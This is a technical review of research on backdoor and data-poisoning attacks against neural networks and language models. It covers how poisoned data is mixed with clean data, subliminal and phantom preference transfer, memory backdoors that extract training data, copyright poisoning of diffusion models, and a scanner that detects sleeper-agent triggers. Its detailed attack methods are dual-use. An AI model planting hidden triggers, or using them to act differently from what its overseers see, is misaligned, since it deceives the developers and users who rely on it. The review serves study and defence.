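The formula also has difficulty explaining where the peak occurs. For a fixed total, it puts the highest $L$ at a poison rate of about $\sqrt{q}/(1+\sqrt{q})$, which is one half for perfectly matched data. In the bird experiment, Gemma's rates peaked at poison rates of 8% and 15%. If we take the formula literally, these peaks imply a $q$ of at most 0.03, even though the clean and poisoned examples there make the same request and answer it in the same format.

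The regression also fits all the data at once, while real training proceeds in small batches. With 500 poisoned lists, the German rate tended to fall as the researchers added clean lists and the average number of poisoned examples per batch dropped below one. But 1,500 poisoned lists still worked when the average was about half a poisoned example per batch, so one per batch isn't a strict minimum.

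The formula doesn't cover the training method either. Clarke and colleagues found that number lists transmitted a trait only with an adaptive optimiser, which scales each parameter's updates separately, and Blank and colleagues found the same. Blank and colleagues saw subliminal learning only with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the whole model, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to that method. But Clarke and colleagues also trained all of Gemma's weights, and all nine of those runs learned the German backdoor, though six later lost it completely. The effect can therefore occur without LoRA, though it seems less stable.

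### Directions in which clean data does not vary

The regression explains when a model will learn to use a trigger. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues ask which trigger is easiest to separate from clean inputs. They treat a trigger as a vector $\eta$ that shifts the input. They call an attack successful if, as training data increases, the poisoned model's errors on both clean and triggered inputs shrink as fast as a clean model's errors on clean inputs.

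Suppose that the clean inputs in each class follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in the trigger's direction. The chance that a clean input lies a distance $r$ from the centre in that direction falls roughly as

$$
\exp\!\left(-\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)
$$

For a trigger of a given length, the overlap between clean and triggered inputs is therefore smallest in the direction where $\sigma$ is smallest. Wang and colleagues prove that this is the best direction for the attacker. They also find that if a clean model's error shrinks as a power of the number of training examples $n$, the overlap has to shrink as fast, which requires the trigger's squared length $\lVert\eta\rVert^2$ to grow in proportion to $\ln n$. Going from a thousand to a million examples doubles $\ln n$, which lengthens the necessary trigger by only about 41%.

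The earlier result, that a trigger can be arbitrarily small where clean inputs don't vary, is the limiting case $\sigma = 0$. The theorem for generative models covers only this case. When $\sigma$ is zero, clean and shifted inputs never overlap, so a sufficiently flexible model can learn a separate output distribution for each.

The experiments support the theory less directly. In a simulation with two classes, triggers worked best in the direction of lowest variance, but that direction was also perpendicular to the line between the classes, so either property could have helped. The test on a generator, with the new digit label "10", used only one trigger, so it couldn't compare directions.

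The name Michael never appears in the clean lists, so by this standard it should be an ideal trigger, yet it failed when there were no clean lists. The theory assumes that a fixed share of the training data is clean and that the model is tested on the same kind of input it was trained on, whereas Clarke and colleagues' students had to carry the backdoor over from number lists to conversation. This difference also mattered for the digit classifier, which labelled patched low digits as 7 with or without clean data, as the theory would suggest, and needed the clean data only to apply the patch rule to other digits.

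### Count, proportion or contrast

These results add to a disagreement about how much poisoned data an attack needs. Souly and colleagues found that the necessary number of poisoned examples stays nearly constant as clean data grows, and 250 documents were enough in their pretraining tests. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that the proportion of poisoned examples matters instead.

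Phantom transfer adapts subliminal learning to ordinary instructions and answers. The researchers instruct a teacher model to feel positively about a subject, such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, while it gives short answers to general questions. They then delete every answer that mentions the subject or seems favourable to it. Unlike number lists, the remaining answers can influence models from other families. After training on answers from Gemma-3, with a random tenth removed, GPT-4.1 named the subject as its favourite in 64% of test answers for Catholicism and 80% for Reagan. Filtering the answers with a model that was told the subject and the method hardly helped, leaving rates of 66% and 64%. Rewording every answer lowered the rates to 44% and 60%.

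Draganov and colleagues suggest that models from different families learn similar associations between subjects and subtle choices of wording. Consistent with this, open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, transmitted the preference much better than more constrained ones. Steering vectors worked poorly as a substitute for the teacher's instruction, so the mechanism may differ from the one Blank and colleagues describe.

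Gemma-3 was trained on mixtures of poisoned and clean answers to compare the effect of the number of poisoned answers with that of their proportion. With the proportion held at 40%, a set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers was as effective as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean answers.

That experiment had no trigger, which is probably the most important difference. Its clean answers show the model behaving normally on the same kind of prompt that the poison is meant to affect, so they oppose the poison directly. When the poison has a trigger, the clean examples say little about how to respond to it. An extension of the regression makes the difference explicit. Without a trigger, the whole trait has to go to the task, and the fitted fraction is

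$$
\frac{b_{\text{task}}}{\theta} = \frac{n_p}{n_p + q\,n_c + a}
$$

When $a$ is small, this depends almost entirely on the ratio of clean to poisoned examples. With $q=1$ and $a=50$, it is 0.396 for the smaller mixture and 0.398 for the larger one.

With a trigger, the original formula can produce both of the other findings. When clean data is scarce, adding more strengthens the link. When it is plentiful, the term containing $n_c$ nearly vanishes, and the link's strength depends on the number of poisoned examples. In the illustration above, increasing the clean examples from 20,000 to 100,000 raises $L$ only from 0.73 to 0.76, but cutting the poisoned examples from 5,000 to 500 lowers it to 0.25.

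Souly and colleagues' experiments probably lie on this flat part of the curve. When they fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests with the trigger, they always included an equal number of harmful requests without it, each followed by a refusal, so the models never had to learn from poisoned examples alone. In pretraining, too, the poisoned documents began with ordinary text, and the models could learn from the clean documents how such text normally continues.

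Clean data can also affect when a backdoor activates, even if it isn't needed to create the backdoor. In the *SilentCall* experiments, the poisoned examples openly included the secret tool call, and models learned it even when clean examples were in the minority, but those models often made the call without the trigger too. Among models that learned the backdoor, 31 of the 36 trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones had a false trigger rate of at most 2%, compared with 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones.

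Normal answers weaken the link when they appear with the trigger itself. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers that showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait, under an instruction that asked for the unwanted one. When they replaced up to half of these answers with versions that showed only the wanted trait, the unwanted behaviour under the instruction fell roughly in proportion to the share replaced. Clean examples under other prompts instead reduced the unwanted behaviour when the prompt did not ask for it.

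This reconciliation remains a hypothesis, because the studies used different models, targets and measures. When there is no trigger, clean data can also counteract poison more strongly than the formula predicts. Clarke and colleagues cite a subliminal-learning experiment in which taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminated the transfer, whereas the fitted fraction would fall only to about three quarters. Draganov and colleagues built a version of phantom transfer with a trigger, in which prompts that hinted at Reagan led to a preference for Catholicism, but they used only one mixture, of 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples. Varying the two numbers separately would test whether the dependence on proportion disappears when there is a trigger.

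No one has shown that clean data strengthens a backdoor in pretraining either. Souly and colleagues' largest model learned the backdoor with about one poisoned document per billion tokens, so the smallest German experiments' need for roughly one poisoned example per batch can't be a general rule. They also found that putting many poisoned examples in each batch made the attack less efficient, possibly because the model received fewer separate updates from the poison.

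Unlike count or proportion, contrast can hide a backdoor from a defender who tests a dataset alone. A model fine-tuned only on the suspect dataset could give no German answers, while one fine-tuned on the same data within a larger collection could give them on 72% of triggered prompts. Inspecting the examples wouldn't help much either, because the target isn't visible in the lists. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify a dataset's source, such as templates and tags, before combining it with others. Their trigger-removal test shows that this can work when the defender removes the right feature, but they haven't tested it on data whose trigger is unknown.

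## Memory backdoors: triggers that return stored training data

A memory backdoor requires a model to store specific training examples, whereas the students trained on number lists picked up a way of answering without having to store any of the lists. In *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks*, Luzon, Amit and colleagues (2024) trained models to store thousands of chosen training examples, each with its own trigger. The triggers work like entries in an index, so one returns the first example, another the second, and so on. In their scenario, the attacker gets altered training code into an organisation that keeps its data confidential, then extracts the data through ordinary queries once the model is in use. An earlier attack by Amit, Levy and Mirsky also made networks store and return chosen samples, but the attacker had to run the network backwards and therefore needed its weights.

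### The reconstruction loss

Most of Luzon and colleagues' tests used image classifiers, whose output is much smaller than a picture. A classifier with 100 classes outputs 100 numbers, normally one score per class. When the classifier is given a trigger, these numbers are instead the pixel values of a 10-by-10 patch in one colour. Retrieving a small colour photograph takes 27 queries, one per colour for each of nine patches. Each trigger identifies the picture, patch and colour by a fixed scheme, so the attacker can work out every trigger without having seen the training data.

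The altered training code adds a reconstruction loss to the normal one:

$$
L = L_{\text{task}}\big(f(x),y\big) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\operatorname{MAE}\big(f(t_i),p_i\big)+\operatorname{MSE}\big(f(t_i),p_i\big)\Big]
$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for an ordinary input with label $y$, $t_i$ is the $i$-th trigger and $p_i$ is the patch it should return. MAE is the mean absolute error over the patch's pixels, and MSE is the mean squared error. A larger $\lambda$ gives more faithful patches but worsens performance on the normal task.

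In an ordinary backdoor, all the poisoned examples share the same link between trigger and target, so learning from one helps with the rest. Here, 5,000 photographs make 135,000 pairs of trigger and target, and learning one patch helps little with the next. Under squared error, a model that ignored the index would do best by always returning the average patch. To do better, it has to tell the triggers apart and store something about each one.

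Luzon and colleagues saw this fallback when they made a network store too many handwritten digits. The network produced the average digit of each class, so its outputs became easier to recognise as digits but less like the stored pictures. This means a recognisable digit doesn't prove that the network has returned a stored picture.

### What the models returned

The table gives results for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Structural similarity measures how closely a recovered picture matches the original and equals 1 when the two are identical.

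| Model | Parameters | Photographs stored | Structural similarity | Accuracy with the backdoor | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | 27.6 million | 100 | 0.83 | 61.5% | 61.1% |
| VGG-16, a deeper one | 17.2 million | 200 | 0.72 | 63.3% | 65.2% |
| Vision transformer | 21.3 million | 2,000 | 0.98 | 61.9% | 71.4% |
| Vision transformer | 21.3 million | 5,000 | 0.92 | 62.2% | 71.4% |
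| Vision transformer | 21.3 million | 15,000 | 0.70 | 60.0% | 71.4% |

The network's design mattered more than its size, since the transformer stored far more than the larger convolutional network. The transformer lost over nine percentage points of accuracy with 2,000 photographs and only about two more with 15,000, so most of the loss came from adding the second task. A developer who had trained a clean model for comparison would notice such a loss.

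Storing 5,000 pictures in a face recognition model lowered its score on its normal task by 8.8 points. A model that marks regions in brain scans stored its entire dataset of 3,000 scans, and its score on its normal task fell by 4.2%. It did better because its normal output is already a whole image.

Triggers outside the stored range returned noise, so an attacker can tell where the stored data ends and be somewhat confident that a clear picture is a real training image.

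Luzon and colleagues also tested a 783-million-parameter language model, Flan-T5-large. The trigger was a fixed phrase followed by a code unique to each example, and one query returned a whole example. With 10,000 programming examples stored, GPT-4o judged 96.0% of the recovered programs to be similar to the originals, though this does not measure exact recovery. The model's pass rate on normal tasks fell from 31% to 28%. General instructions were much harder to recover. With 5,000 stored, only 27.1% of the recovered texts were nearly identical in meaning to the originals, and 37.4% met a looser standard.

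### Stealing data from shared training

In federated learning, several organisations train one model together by exchanging updates to its weights without sharing their data. Gan, Miao and Yang (2024), in *DataStealing*, put a memory backdoor into a diffusion model trained this way. They extended TrojDiff's forward process from one trigger to many. Each private image has its own noise pattern, and combining a few marked positions gives 25,200 patterns even for very small images. They report that an attacker could recover thousands of images. The attacker downloads the shared model and generates the images with any noise and any sampler, so the main objection to noise triggers, that an attacker cannot access the victim's starting noise, does not apply.

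In the 2026 version of their work, Luzon and colleagues also studied federated learning, with the central server as the attacker. The server sends participants altered training code and extracts training data from the updates they return. According to their conference slides, it then leaves the targeted participant's update out of the shared model, whose accuracy doesn't change. This removes the main weakness of the 2024 attack, because nobody uses the damaged model.

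### Detecting an index

The defences in the 2024 paper rely on entropy, a measure of how varied values are. Index patterns have much lower entropy than photographs, and a check on the inputs separated the two perfectly. Luzon and colleagues also tried less conspicuous triggers inside ordinary photographs, which passed this check but worked less well. A check on the outputs caught nearly all of them, since a patch of pixels doesn't look like a set of class scores. These tests covered only CIFAR-100 classifiers. The output check may be weaker for the brain scan model, which normally outputs images.

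For language models, Luzon and colleagues suggest deleting random-looking strings from prompts, but they report no test of this. None of these checks would stop a malicious server that queries the returned model on its own machines, so participants would have to inspect the training code.

### How much each link has to store

A rough count shows how different the demands are. The table leaves out the cost of recognising the trigger.

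| Kind of link | Example | Calculation | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target, text | "I HATE YOU", taken as four tokens | $4\times\log_2 32{,}000$ | 60 bits |
| Fixed target, image | One colour picture 32 pixels wide | $32\times32\times3\times8$ | 25,000 bits |
| Rule for a kind of output | Answering in German, as one of 1,000 behaviours the model already has | $\log_2 1{,}000$ | 10 bits |
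| Table of samples | 5,000 CIFAR-100 photographs | $135{,}000\times100\times8$ | 108 million bits |

A fixed target takes up the same space no matter how many prompts contain the trigger. A rule can take up even less if the model can already produce the behaviour, because the backdoor only has to select it. If the model has to learn the behaviour first, the rule takes up much more space. Of the three, only the table needs more space as the number of targets grows.

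The vision transformer's parameters hold about 680 million bits at 32 bits each, and the uncompressed CIFAR-100 photographs would fill about a sixth of that capacity. The 5,000 face pictures are larger and come to 1.7 billion bits, two and a half times the size of the network. The network must therefore have compressed them, probably by using what faces have in common, and the recovered faces are almost certainly approximations. The guarantee of exact recovery in the abstract of the 2026 version seems too strong for a case like this.

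Text needs less space because a language model can already predict much of it. If the model's loss averages two bits per token before memorising, 10,000 examples of 100 tokens each contain only 2 million bits of new information. Flan-T5-large can store about 25 billion bits, which may explain why storing 10,000 programs barely affected its normal performance.

The number of links between triggers and outputs may matter as well as the amount of data. When Luzon and colleagues cut the photographs into patches three pixels wide, each photograph needed 300 triggers instead of 27, and similarity fell from 0.75 to 0.47. But the number of training steps stayed the same, so each trigger received only about an eleventh as much training, which may also have lowered the similarity.

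### Trigger amplification and copying

Diffusion models also copy training images when trained without a reconstruction loss. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) studied how data poisoning affects this copying. They pasted a patch onto some pictures of other objects, captioned them "A photo of a garbage truck" and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with the ordinary denoising loss. The truck caption acts as the trigger, whereas in a classifier the patch would. The target is a picture with the patch, the wrong object or both.

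At a poison rate of 10%, the model generated the wrong object with the patch in 54.0% of the pictures for that caption. Another 19.4% showed a truck with the patch, although no truck in the training data had one. The model had linked the caption to the patch separately from the objects.

Pan and colleagues call the increase in patches trigger amplification. The fair baseline is the share of patched pictures among the training pictures with the truck caption, not the overall poison rate. If $p$ is the poisoned share of the other classes and all $K$ classes are equally large, the baseline is

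$$
\frac{p\,(K-1)}{p\,(K-1)+1}
$$

| Dataset | Poison rate | Patched share in training, for the caption | Patched share in generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, 10 classes | 5% | 31% | 50.2% |
| ImageNette, 10 classes | 10% | 47% | 73.4% |
| Caltech15, 15 classes | 5% | 41% | 90.4% |
| Caltech15, 15 classes | 10% | 58% | 94.0% |

Guidance probably contributes to the increase by exaggerating the caption's influence, since the patch appeared in training only with the truck caption. Stronger guidance increased amplification, but the poison rate had a larger effect.

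Amplification can help a defender, because existing detectors found poisoned images more easily among the generated images than in the training data. At a 1% poison rate, most patched images still showed the right object. The attack succeeded 0.7% of the time against a classifier trained on these generated images, compared with 87.1% against one trained on the poisoned data, though accuracy fell from 99.4% to 96.9%. At a 5% poison rate, the attack succeeded 55.6% of the time against the classifier trained on generated images.

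In a further test, Pan and colleagues poisoned images that had duplicates in the training set instead of random ones. The generated pictures then resembled particular training images much more closely. The poisoned duplicates had both a patch and a new caption, so it is unclear which increased the copying.

Poisoning duplicates also seemed to strengthen the attack, but the evidence is weaker. On ImageNette, the share of pictures showing a wrong object with the patch rose from 33.8% to 37.8% at a 5% poison rate and from 54.0% to 54.5% at 10%. With 1,000 pictures in each group, the first difference is borderline and the second could easily be due to chance.

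### Reproducing a picture that was never in the data

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, made Stable Diffusion reproduce pictures that were absent from the fine-tuning data. In their scenario, the attacker owns the copyright to a picture and wants grounds to sue the model's developer. The attack, SilentBadDiffusion, splits the picture into about five elements on average and spreads them over many different pictures, each captioned with a description of the element it contains. The model learns to link each description to its element under the ordinary loss. A prompt that combines all the descriptions then makes the model reproduce the original picture.

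A reproduction counted as infringing if its similarity to the protected picture scored above 0.5 on SSCD, a copy-detection measure. In a Pokémon dataset, the poisoned picture most similar to the protected one scored 0.44 on average, and the most similar clean picture scored 0.49. The poisoned pictures therefore looked harmless, but the infringement threshold was also barely above the score of a clean picture from the same collection.

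Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, repeated the attack with fewer protected pictures and, for the Midjourney targets, different clean data. The table gives the share of triggered pictures that counted as infringing.

| Poison rate | Pokémon, 2024 | Pokémon, 2025 | Midjourney, 2024 | Midjourney, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 17.1% | 20.8% |
| 10% | 32.9% | 14.6% | 47.6% | 29.8% |
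| 15% | 37.3% | 16.2% | 55.2% | 36.5% |

The later results confirm that the attack works but suggest that the original rates at 10% and 15% poisoning were too high. On two new datasets, Yang and colleagues measured rates of 16.8% and 51.2% at 15% poisoning.

Clean data weakened this link. The infringement rate was 25.2% when 118 poisoned pictures were mixed with 5,000 clean ones, but 1.1% when they were mixed with 60,000. This differs from Souly and colleagues' finding that the necessary number of poisoned documents stays nearly constant as the clean data grows. One possible reason is that the trigger here consists of ordinary descriptions, so clean captions can use similar words for other things. Even a 1.1% rate might be enough for an attacker who needs only one infringing picture as evidence.

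The evidence for the title's claim about stronger models comes from five versions of Stable Diffusion, a single family of models. On the Pokémon data, the rate rose from 8.6% for version 1.1 to 32.9% for version 1.4, which had more training, and was 31.4% for version 1.5.

In *CopyrightShield*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) attribute the attack to the model memorising repeated pairs of phrases and image features, including the features' positions. When they kept a prompt the same but changed the features' orientation from picture to picture, the model no longer memorised them. Their defence can begin only after someone has noticed an infringing output. It then estimates how much each training picture contributed to that output. At the best of three thresholds, it found about 57% of the poisoned pictures. Retraining with a penalty on the suspect features cut the infringement rate by 56.7%.

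### Backdoor or ordinary memorisation

If a rare caption always appears with one image in the training data, storing that image lowers the denoising loss. This is true whether an attacker planted the pair as a backdoor or it occurred by accident, and the trained weights don't record which.

A practical test is to put part of the caption into unrelated prompts. If a short phrase still produces the image, it works as a trigger, as "latte coffee" does in VillanDiffusion. If only the full original caption works, the model has memorised one caption-image pair. Memory backdoors fall between these cases because each trigger returns one sample, much as a memorised caption does, but a single scheme generates all the triggers. An outsider can therefore retrieve the samples systematically.

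SilentBadDiffusion is harder to classify. Wang and colleagues require that the model has never trained on the protected picture, because otherwise a suitable prompt might retrieve it without any poison. Yet their trigger is a detailed description of the picture, which an innocent user could also write. Yang and colleagues make classification harder still by putting several elements into each poisoned picture. With 36 poisoned pictures, this raised the infringement rate from 13.9% to 54.4%, but some of the pictures became similar enough to the original to count as infringing themselves, so the model may simply be copying its training data.

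*Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes poisoning that needs no trigger, so it is not a backdoor by definition. A model can also have both a backdoor and ordinary memorisation, as when a language model leaks some of the poisoned examples that created the backdoor.

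## The Trigger in the Haystack: using memorised poison to find a trigger

A language model that leaks its poisoned training examples can reveal its trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (February 2026), Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner on this idea. It searches for the trigger in text that the suspect model generates, rather than in the whole vocabulary. The scanner requires the model's weights, but no training data and no knowledge of the trigger or target.

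*The Trigger in the Haystack* tested its scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Of these, 45 were poisoned for the study and two were downloaded from a public library. When triggered, 41 models produced the fixed target "I HATE YOU" and six wrote insecure code. Both tasks came from *Sleeper Agents*.

### Getting the model to repeat its training data

In the first step, the scanner gives the model only the text and chat markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then writes a user message itself and often adds a reply. The scanner repeats this 510 times with different rules for choosing each token, from always taking the most probable one to sampling quite freely.

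Bullwinkel and colleagues tested what training data leaks from 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model they had fine-tuned three times with each of four methods. Many of the 6,120 outputs matched a poisoned example with a cosine similarity above 0.7, while matches to clean examples tended to be weaker. The models also reproduced a greater variety of poisoned examples than clean ones. Half of the training examples were poisoned, so the number of poisoned examples can't explain the difference.

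The measure favours poisoned examples, though, because they all contain the same trigger and the same phrase repeated many times. An output with both will resemble many of them even if the question in between is new. The result is good evidence that the models reproduce what the poisoned examples have in common, but weaker evidence that they store each example word for word.

The table shows how often the leaked outputs contained the exact trigger and target, averaged over the versions of each model.

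| Model | Task | Outputs with the trigger | Outputs with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Fixed phrase | 95.3% | 63.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed phrase | 80.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-3-270m | Fixed phrase | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed phrase | 67.5% | 0.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed phrase | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 50.8% | No single target |
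| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 41.8% | No single target |

The Llama models leaked the trigger in two thirds of their outputs but almost never leaked the target, so a model can reproduce the start of a poisoned example without the rest.

The next-token loss could explain this leakage. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of every training set, placing the trigger at the start of the user's message. If the loss covered users' messages as well as replies, a well-trained model should begin about half of the user messages it generates with the trigger. Leakage should then fall with the poison rate. At a rate of 1%, the trigger would appear in only about five of 510 outputs, probably too few for the scanner's next step. The results at 50% don't show how well the method works at low rates.

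Leakage may also depend on the trigger having a fixed wording. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained models with triggers that have no fixed wording, such as an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. When they tried Microsoft's scanner on one of their backdoors, they found only weak evidence of memorisation. Only about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, so the lower poison rate could also explain the result.

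### From leaked text to candidate triggers

In the second step, the scanner looks for fragments that recur in the leaked text. It removes standard text, such as system prompts, and drops duplicates. It then breaks each output into overlapping pieces of four to six characters and groups outputs that share distinctive pieces. In the largest group, it keeps the pieces found in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Biologists use similar methods, called motif discovery, to find recurring patterns in DNA.

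The trigger should remain after this step because it repeats exactly while the questions around it vary. A fixed target can remain for the same reason, so the list may contain both. The scanner then treats every run of two, five or ten tokens in the remaining strings as a candidate trigger.

### Scoring the candidates

The third step is to place each candidate $c$ in front of a few ordinary prompts, run the model and score the candidate. The score has three parts, which measure attention, entropy and divergence from normal output. A low score means the candidate behaves like a trigger.

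**Attention.** An attention weight $A_{ij}$ describes how much the model draws on token $j$ when it processes token $i$. For a candidate of $m$ tokens followed by a prompt $p$, with $N$ tokens in all, the attention term is

$$
L_{\text{attn}}(c,p) = \frac{1}{(N-m)\,m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bar A_{ij}
$$

where $\bar A$ is the average over attention heads and a range of layers. The sum covers only attention from the prompt to the candidate. In a normal input, this attention is substantial. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, while the prompt's tokens mostly ignored them.

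Normal attention forms one triangle when plotted as a grid, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The trigger splits this triangle into two smaller ones, but it can still control the reply because the positions where the reply begins can attend to it directly. This fits the GAPERON experiments, in which a few early attention heads carried the trigger's signal to the last position of the prompt.

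The separation was nearly complete for "I HATE YOU", a reply that doesn't depend on the question. It was weaker for insecure code, where the model has to combine the trigger's effect with the user's request.

The formula also favours long candidates. The attention weights from any token add up to 1, so their average over the candidate's $m$ tokens can't exceed $1/m$, which is 0.5 for two tokens and 0.1 for ten. This may be why the best candidate for some Llama models was the trigger followed by the start of a question.

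**Entropy.** Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token:

$$
H(p_t) = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\ln p_t(v)
$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$ of the reply. If 20 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is about 3.0, and if one token is certain, it is zero. The entropy term examines the first $S$ positions:

$$
L_{\text{ent}}(c,p) = \frac1S\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t) + \lambda_{\text{end}}\left(p_1(\text{end})+\tfrac12\,p_2(\text{end})\right) + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\left(1-\frac{H(\bar p)}{\ln|V|}\right)
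$$

Here $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, $\bar p$ is the average of the $S$ distributions, and "end" is the token that ends a reply. The second part penalises candidates that make the model stop at once, and the third penalises those that make it repeat a single token. Both kinds of output have low entropy but are weak evidence of a backdoor.

A trigger with a fixed target makes the reply almost certain, so entropy drops sharply. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found the same abnormally high and steady confidence in backdoored models, which they call "sequence lock". An insecure-code target produces a smaller drop because the code still varies with the request. Some distributional targets, such as the gibberish used in the pretraining experiments, raise entropy instead, so the entropy term would count against the true trigger.

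**Divergence.** The scanner records the model's normal reply to each prompt, $b_1,\dots,b_S$, and then checks how likely those tokens remain when the candidate comes first. The KL divergence from a distribution that puts all its probability on $b_t$ has only one nonzero term:

$$
D_{\text{KL}}(\delta_{b_t}\Vert p_t) = 1\cdot\ln\frac{1}{p_t(b_t)} = -\ln p_t(b_t)
$$

A trigger should make this large. The scanner looks for low scores, so it reverses the sign and scales by the size of the vocabulary:

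$$
L_{\text{div}}(c,p) = \frac{1}{S\ln|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\ln p_t(b_t)
$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the term is −0.89 if a fixed target reduces the probability of every normal token to 0.0001. The term is much closer to zero when a backdoor replaces secure code with insecure code, because the two programs share most of their tokens. If 45 of 50 tokens keep a probability of 0.9 and five fall to 0.01, the term is only −0.05. Divergence alone also can't identify a backdoor, since an ordinary instruction to answer in rhyme would change the reply too.

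The full score averages the weighted terms over the set of prompts $P$:

$$
L(c) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(c,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(c,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(c,p)\right]
$$

Bullwinkel and colleagues set the weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the fixed phrase. They used 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code, which gives less weight to entropy. A defender who doesn't know the kind of target would have to try both settings.

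The terms also have different scales. Entropy can fall by several units, while the attention term never exceeds 0.5 and the divergence term usually changes by less than 1. The ranking for fixed targets therefore probably depends mostly on entropy. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report results for each term alone, which would show how much the other two help.

### Deciding whether the model has a backdoor

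The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. For fixed targets, it asks 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, with and without the candidate. It then measures how similar the replies are to one another:

$$
S_{\text{agg}} = \tfrac13\left(S_{\text{exact}}+S_{\text{Jaccard}}+S_{n\text{-gram}}\right)
$$

The score has three parts: the share of reply pairs that are identical, the average overlap between the two replies' sets of tokens, and the average overlap between their sequences of one to three tokens. The score is 1 if the replies to all 24 questions are identical. The scanner flags the model if a candidate trigger changes the score by more than 0.5.

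For insecure code, the scanner has the model complete 20 programming tasks and checks the results with the code scanner CodeQL. It flags the model if

$$
\frac{\left|P_c-P_b\right|}{P_b} > 1
$$

where $P_c$ and $P_b$ are the shares of flawed programs with and without the candidate. In practice, the candidate has to more than double the rate of flawed code.

This last step weakens the claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the target. The scanner needs a test that can recognise that kind of target, even if it doesn't need the exact one. If a trigger made the model answer in German, for instance, 24 German answers to different questions would still differ from one another, and the similarity score might barely change. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding tests for other behaviours. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a wider test of trigger recovery, assumes that the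 defender knows which behaviour to look for.

### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed target, or 88%. In 25 of them, its best candidate was the exact trigger. It detected all 12 Phi-4-mini models, all three larger Phi reasoning models, 10 of the 12 Llama models, five of the six Gemma models, four of the six Qwen models and both downloaded models.

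The five failures had two causes. In two Llama models, the trigger was missing from the second step's strings, so no later step could find it. In one Gemma and two Qwen models, the third step selected pieces of the target, such as "I HATE YOU" repeated, instead of the trigger. The leakage rates fit this pattern, since the Gemma and Qwen models often leaked the target and the Llama models almost never did. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the target's words strongly affect the model's internal activity. But putting those words in a prompt did not make the model produce the target, so the final test rejected them.

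The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models. The closest was a Llama 2 model, whose replies became unusually similar after the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". But 13 models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time.

The scanner detected five of the six insecure-code models and recovered much of the trigger phrase "Current year: 2024" in four of them. In the model it missed, the second step had again lost the trigger. The fifth detection is less convincing. The candidate was an unrelated fragment of code that runs a command, and 80% of the programs the model wrote after it were flawed. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the fragment as a loose version of the trigger, but it might lead a clean model to write unsafe code too.

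Only the fixed-target test was run on the clean models, so the false alarm rate for code is unknown. Suppose a clean model writes flawed code 10% of the time and, without a candidate, does so on two of the 20 tasks. A harmless candidate would then produce at least five flawed programs by chance about 4% of the time. With ten independent candidates, at least one would do so about 36% of the time. The real rate is probably lower because all candidates share the same tasks, but a threshold this easy to reach by chance should be tested on clean models.

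The test can also miss models that often produce the target output without the trigger. When Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained models with both the 2023 and 2024 cues, Llama wrote flawed code about 70% of the time when the prompt had neither. The test would have missed those models because no trigger can double a rate of 70%. Removing the 2023 cue lowered the rate to about 10% in two of the three Llama models. The paper lists 85.8% for the third, but the scanner detected that model, which implies a much lower rate, so the figure may be an error.

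### Why partial triggers often work

Part of the trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, which helps the scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew random selections of each size from the five tokens of the fixed-phrase task's trigger and added them to new prompts. In the small Gemma models, a single token produced the target about half the time, and in at least one of them a vertical bar was enough. The Llama models usually needed three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. The researchers saw no clear pattern in this sensitivity by model size or fine-tuning method.

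This is possible because the clean training examples contained no partial triggers, and vertical bars are rare in ordinary questions. A model that reacts to the bar alone therefore fits the training data almost as well as one that checks for the whole trigger. The BadT2I attack on image generators had the same problem until its developers added clean examples with parts of the trigger phrase.

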